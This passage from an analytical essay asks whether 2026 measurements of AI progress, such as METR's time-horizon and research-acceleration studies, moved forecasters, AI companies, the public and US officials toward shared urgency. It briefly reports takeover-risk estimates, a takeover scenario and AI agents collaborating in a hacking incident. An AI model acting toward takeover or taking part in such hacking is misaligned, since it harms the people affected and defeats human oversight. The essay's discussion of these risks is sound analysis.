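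*AI 2027* partly tests whether time horizons are a good guide to research acceleration, because it predicted both. By November 2026, horizons were well behind the scenario. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put research acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own forecasts had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is uncertain, so the lead may turn out smaller, but anyone who used horizons to judge how close AI was to speeding up its own research would have been reassured while research acceleration was ahead of the scenario.

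Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests the opposite error, that time horizons exaggerate what models can do in practice. Both could be true, since researchers might get a large speedup from models that finish only short pieces of work, as long as people choose the pieces and combine them. Time horizons would then be a poor guide to research acceleration, and forecasters would do better to measure the acceleration directly.

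A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows that people can predict benchmark scores well and still learn little about AGI from them. The AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly from its own audience, to predict scores on five benchmarks about a year ahead, and Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
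| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first three starting scores include OpenAI's early results for o3, which some respondents did not have when they answered.

Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and the rest expected it later. The later group predicted the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI observes that someone can expect AGI to take decades because they think benchmarks measure it badly, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. A good record of predicting benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose date for AGI to trust.

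The respondents predicted some real-world effects less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. A single outcome is weak evidence that a 30% forecast was wrong, but the written explanations suggest that respondents misjudged the risk. Many asked whether AI could invent new threats and underestimated how much it could help people with only basic training.

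### Yudkowsky's two-year challenge

Yudkowsky's challenge to the conference panel in 2017 was meant to show that even experts can't say with confidence what AI will fail to do within two years. The forecasts since 2025 support him in one important respect, because nobody reliably predicted that the trend would steepen. On the seven-month trend, week-long software tasks were due in November 2027, some 31 months after o3. Someone relying on that trend in April 2025 could have answered the challenge by saying that no model would do a week's work by April 2027, and would have been wrong after about 17 months. Expertise gave limited protection against such errors, as Cotra came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey but abandoned a one-year forecast after seven weeks.

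Trend forecasters did better than the panel's silence would suggest. From o3 to METR's November 2026 update, the longest time horizon grew 22-fold, and the long-run trend missed the final level by a factor of 3.3. A forecaster who considered more than one growth rate would have done better. Starting from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon in November 2025, doubling times of 196.5 days, 130.8 days and 3.6 months give horizons of 18, 35 and 50 hours a year later, a range that includes METR's figure of about 40.

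Year-ahead predictions about AI in general have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, graded its own 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate depends on how bold the predictions are, so it can't be fairly compared with the accuracy of METR's curve. But forecasters can learn more from a missed extrapolation than from a failed yes-or-no prediction, because the size of the miss, such as a horizon 3.6 times as long as expected, shows roughly how much faster progress has been.

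Yudkowsky also expected each advance to leave people about as unsure as before. This was too pessimistic for time horizons, because the measurements of 2025 and 2026 gave forecasters good reason to abandon the seven-month doubling time, and several did. He may still be right about AGI. Kokotajlo changed the horizon he considered necessary by a factor of three in three months, Greenblatt expected years to pass between AI completing month-long tasks and automating research, and respondents who disagreed about AGI by decades could agree about next year's scores. Better horizon data will not settle those disagreements unless forecasters also state in advance what they expect a model with a given horizon to do in an AI company's research, so that people can test those expectations as well as the horizon trend.

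## Whether measured trends have produced shared urgency

An alarm is useful because it gets people to act before they have settled arguments like these, and the last dispute is whether any AI curve has done that. In 2026, employees and chief executives of leading AI companies called for slower development. Several well-known forecasters also said that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might be a year or two away. The curves had steepened by then, but a hacking incident, reports of misuse or AI solutions to famous math problems could also have alarmed people. The reaction can be attributed to a curve only if the curve came first and the people who reacted gave it as a reason.

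### Forecasters after November 5

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, provides the clearest case. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 16, 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their forecasts had barely changed. They now preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, rather than time horizon, because nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to automate coding. An uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend.

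On November 5, METR published its study of Anthropic's faster pace. Five days later, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, the most aggressive forecast in the group. By November, Lifland and colleagues write, all of them expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They cite METR's report as the biggest reason for the change and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

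The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from their full model, using only the runs that matched METR's estimate for November. Extrapolating Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027. The latest came from extrapolating the speedups that AI company employees report for themselves. Several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so a mistake about that company would affect them together, and the dates are not fully independent confirmation of one another.

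Other people spoke publicly within two weeks. On November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Three days later he released an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and had recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. Christiano wants the leading companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can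 protect their models and research secrets from theft.

The next day, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) responded to Christiano's warning in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. He was already shortening his forecasts because of recent events, and he cited Christiano's standing in the field as a reason to take the warning seriously. Later that month, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil is the more skeptical of the two, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

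| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | the same | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | over 50% before 2029 |
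| Ege Erdil | the same | about 20% before 2029 |

Most of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They concern different milestones, but the last two are comparable. Kokotajlo's probability is more than twice Erdil's, yet the two agreed that either number is high enough to require a serious plan. Neither treats uncertain odds as a reason to wait, as the person in Yudkowsky's thought experiment does, but they haven't settled on a policy P. One of them warns that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," a line Patel uses as the episode's subtitle.

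### A report that told people what they could have known

Mowshowitz thought many of these people had changed their minds late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he writes, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," and asks whether they really needed METR's researchers before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

The dates partly support him, since anyone willing to trust Anthropic's figures could have revised their forecast in September. Anthropic had already reported a speedup in the Opus 5.5 system card late that month. It also published a chart in September showing that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended that chart and got near-complete automation by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz points out that this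 is about the same result as Lifland and colleagues got.

But Mowshowitz himself notes that the people best placed to know were surprised too. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic was about to sell shares and might exaggerate its progress, so an estimate from outsiders who had seen internal data was better evidence than the same number from the company. The report therefore gave new information to anyone who had distrusted Anthropic's figures.

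If Mowshowitz is right that METR's report added little, that would make it more like a fire alarm, which works because everyone hears it. The report gave forecasters a date and a number they could all refer to. Within twelve days, Lifland and colleagues, Patel, Christiano and Häggström had published their views, and some cited one another.

These cases are only partly comparable to a fire alarm, because most of these people changed their probabilities. Someone who had privately believed in a 2027 date and said so only after November 5 would better illustrate what an alarm does. The AI Futures Project had been willing to issue public warnings since *AI 2027*, and in August it published proposals for pacing American AI development, so it didn't need an alarm to make speaking out acceptable. Patel changed his mind over three months and says debates with other people were part of the reason.

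Reacting to other people's worry can also mislead. If Häggström becomes more worried because Christiano is, and a reader becomes more worried because both are, the reader may count the same evidence twice. Latané and Darley's students made the opposite mistake when they took their neighbors' calm as evidence. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasts have moved in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility.

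### The companies' call to slow down

Before METR's report, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, 2026. Stan (2026) covered it the same day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter later reached 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that society may need the option to gain time, but that no company or country can realistically slow down alone.

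John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter and described it in almost the same terms as Yudkowsky's essay, writing that "this statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". An employee who worries privately about the pace of AI doesn't know how many colleagues or competitors agree. After the letter, each signatory could see the names of more than a thousand others, many at rival companies.

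The chief executives followed in September. In an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Brewster (2026) recounts in *'Dario is right'* that Sam Altman agreed shortly afterward and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Murphy (2026) reported their support the same day in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman and Musk probably had reasons to slow down before that Saturday but didn't want to be alone in saying so, and found it easier once a competitor had gone first.

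Agreeing in public required little of them, however. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the consensus a rare moment but pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) stressed that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. METR's November study, which covered Anthropic until late October, gives a rough check. It estimated that the company was still improving its models at about twice its former pace seven weeks after Amodei, its chief executive, had called for a slowdown. This shows that the September statements had not yet produced a slowdown there, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since Amodei had called for companies to slow down together.

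In November, Amodei published a more detailed second part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes it as a five-part vision for legislation, plus steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, and on this he disagrees with Lifland and colleagues and with Christiano.

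If the time horizons METR measures double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90. A waiting period of either length would therefore delay progress by less than one doubling, even if nothing else improved in the meantime. Amodei's proposal also needs a definition of "much stronger". Legislators could define it using a capabilities index, but they would face the same difficulties Anthropic did with its factor of two.

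### Incidents, misuse and everyday experience

The two calls from the companies came soon after bad news. A caption in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) places the letter after an "extensive OpenAI security incident". According to Brewster, Amodei's September essay appeared days after Anthropic revealed attempts to use Claude to create bioweapons, spy on Ukraine and scam people on dating apps.

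The wording of the two appeals suggests that incidents were not the whole explanation. People alarmed mainly by a security failure would probably ask for better security, and people alarmed by misuse would ask for stronger safeguards on existing models. The employees instead asked for control over the pace of automated AI development, and Amodei wanted capabilities to improve more slowly. The letter mentions no incident. Its stated reason is that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is a forecast about a trend. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher who signed the letter, wrote that "the pace of progress is itself accelerating" and that her group saw this directly in its evaluations of AI agents, including CyberGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit software flaws.

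This evidence has limits. People don't always give their real reasons, and someone frightened by an incident might prefer to cite a trend because it sounds more scientific. METR's November study came after both appeals, so it couldn't have influenced them. If a measured trend persuaded insiders, it was probably one they could see before the public did. OpenAI published one example in September. Patel recounts that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, nearly three doublings in about three months. Employees saw this growth while outsiders were still waiting for new points on METR's chart.

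Trends and incidents can also work together, as Yudkowsky and Soares's view of warnings would suggest. A steeper trend could have persuaded some insiders that AI development needed to be slowed, and an incident could then have given them an occasion to say so. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Häggström describes Christiano's takeover scenario as a much larger version of that incident. He uses the incident to explain what could go wrong and the signs of automated research to explain why it could happen soon.

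Patel's own account shows how hard it is to separate the causes. He cites METR's factor of two, OpenAI's spending figures and Anthropic's 26%. But he calls the explosion of AI's abilities in mathematics "a really important update" and explains it through a series of achievements. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. People can see this trend without a fitted line because each achievement is a yes-or-no fact, like whether the lake froze in the climate experiments. Patel's case supports the idea that measured curves work better when people can attach such facts to them.

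Christiano's reasons are closer to a measured trend. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, his main short-term worry is that "the process of AI development itself is increasingly automated", which then supplies more and better labor for AI research. In that interview, Patel also raises a measurement that points the other way: revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found that AI progress had doubled.

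Everyday use of AI can make people less worried as well as more. The first objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) comes from Jim, a reader who uses AI at work every day and writes that "this is not what I am seeing at all." Patel partly agrees, having argued for a year and a half that the models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. Jim's experience and METR's measurements can both be accurate, because METR measured acceleration inside an AI company, on well-defined tasks and with models that Jim cannot use, while he sees public models doing messier work. It is natural for such a reader to trust daily experience over a measured trend.

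### What the skeptics dispute

A skeptic can reject the measurements, accept them but deny that they mean much, or accept the measurements and their significance but oppose the proposed response. Only the first kind of disagreement is likely to end with more data.

Ramez Naam comes nearest to disputing the data. In September 2026, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued that there was no sign of acceleration and that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simplified version shows what this means. Suppose each improvement in AI leads, through better AI researchers, to a further improvement r times as large. One initial improvement then produces a total of

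1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and progress feeds itself. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, r is between 0.1 and 0.2 and the total is only 1.11 to 1.25. AI's help with research would add a useful 11–25% and then fade out.

METR's study undermines Naam's first claim more than the second. It found acceleration at Anthropic by including internal models that outsiders could not see in September. But a company can double its pace with AI's help and still find each further improvement harder to get. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) attributes this view to the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but calculate that each unit of it has cost more than the last. Naam also says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated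 AI and that everyone needs better data, so a change in the measured trends could change his mind.

Most of the other skeptics accept the data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thanks Anthropic for publishing its chart of automated research but denies that it implies an approaching intelligence explosion. He draws a comparison with software engineering, where a year earlier many people expected output to surge once AI wrote nearly all the code. He argues that many teams have reached that point but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects AI to take over any research task that people can specify, and people to keep doing the work between those tasks.

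In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) also foresees a massive acceleration in engineering, which he thinks will make experiments much easier without making models dramatically different in nature. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, and agrees with the alarmed side about the direction. None of these writers would have to change their minds if METR's next estimate were 2.5, because they disagree about what the number implies.

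Noah Smith doubts that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. He wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would probably soon be so in most or all of them, with or without an explosion. On this view, a threshold on research acceleration could measure the wrong danger, because a company might build systems that people struggle to control without ever crossing it.

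Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules an industry shapes for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can pay for risk assessments and outside testing more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would mainly burden companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. More data on acceleration can't resolve his objection to the plan, since a company may be right about a danger and still propose rules that suit it. Evidence from METR helps a little because METR doesn't sell models, but with so much redacted, a suspicious official still has to take much of the case on trust.

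People who disagree about what a trend means can still agree on policy. Narayanan thinks that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could upset the balance of control, and he considers it a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. The signatories of the July letter want tools to control the pace of the same kind of automated development. Although he expects people to remain necessary and the signatories fear otherwise, both could support a rule that keeps people in the loop.

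### The news and the US government

METR's chart reached a general audience well before the November study. In February 2026, Sky News ran a story about it, which appears in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). The reporter wrote that it could seem as if the whole tech world was waiting on one graph, and that the result for Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". METR's Joel Becker, who had stopped paying into a pension because of the trend, called the situation serious and accelerating.

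The same story gave readers good reasons to stay calm. It explained that the chart measures tasks at which models fail half the time, that Becker was increasingly nervous about METR's measurements, and that employment figures in Britain and the United States showed little effect from AI. It added that progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down". This was responsible reporting of a very uncertain measurement, but it could frighten one reader and reassure another, and neither would know how the other had reacted.

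The panic the story described was also confined to people in tech. In November, AP reported METR's finding to general readers on the day it came out. To find out whether such coverage created shared urgency, pollsters would have to ask people not only whether they were worried about AI, but also why, and whether they thought most other people were worried. The last question matters because people can all be worried, like the residents behind their drapes, without knowing that the others are.

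Some officials have heard the argument directly. Kokotajlo testified on September 30 to a US Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project. After METR's report, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz backed the idea so that legislators could read the evidence the company had redacted. A subpoena would help with the second test, because officials can't interpret evidence the same way if they haven't seen it. They would also need to define what they were regulating. Lorica thinks the METR study makes it more urgent to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. In late November, four months after the employees' letter, Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain.

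### The four tests for each audience

| Audience | Early enough? | Same reading? | Do they know that others agree? | Agreed response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters and researchers | Perhaps for a pause, but not for a ten-year research program | On the faster pace, but not on where it leads | Yes, within two weeks of METR's report | No |
| AI company staff and leaders | Yes, months before METR's report | Largely, among those who spoke | Yes, through the letter and the September statements | On slowing down together, but not on terms |
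| General public | Yes, from February 2026 | No | No sign of it | No |
| US officials | Yes, through the letter and the Senate testimony | Unclear | No sign of it | No |

The companies come closest to passing, but a published curve is least likely to be the cause in their case, because their staff had internal figures, models that nobody else could use and firsthand knowledge of the incidents. METR's report clearly changed minds among forecasters, who can write and persuade but can't stop a training run. The US government could stop one, but there is little evidence that any curve has led it to act.

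Officials and companies can act together quickly in other circumstances. At the start of December, the White House cyber director's office and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued another. Both groups urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies, several of them direct competitors, could all recommend the same step because the US standards agency, NIST, had published the replacement methods in 2024. The people who want to pace AI have no such standard to adopt, which is why the July letter asks the government to help develop one.
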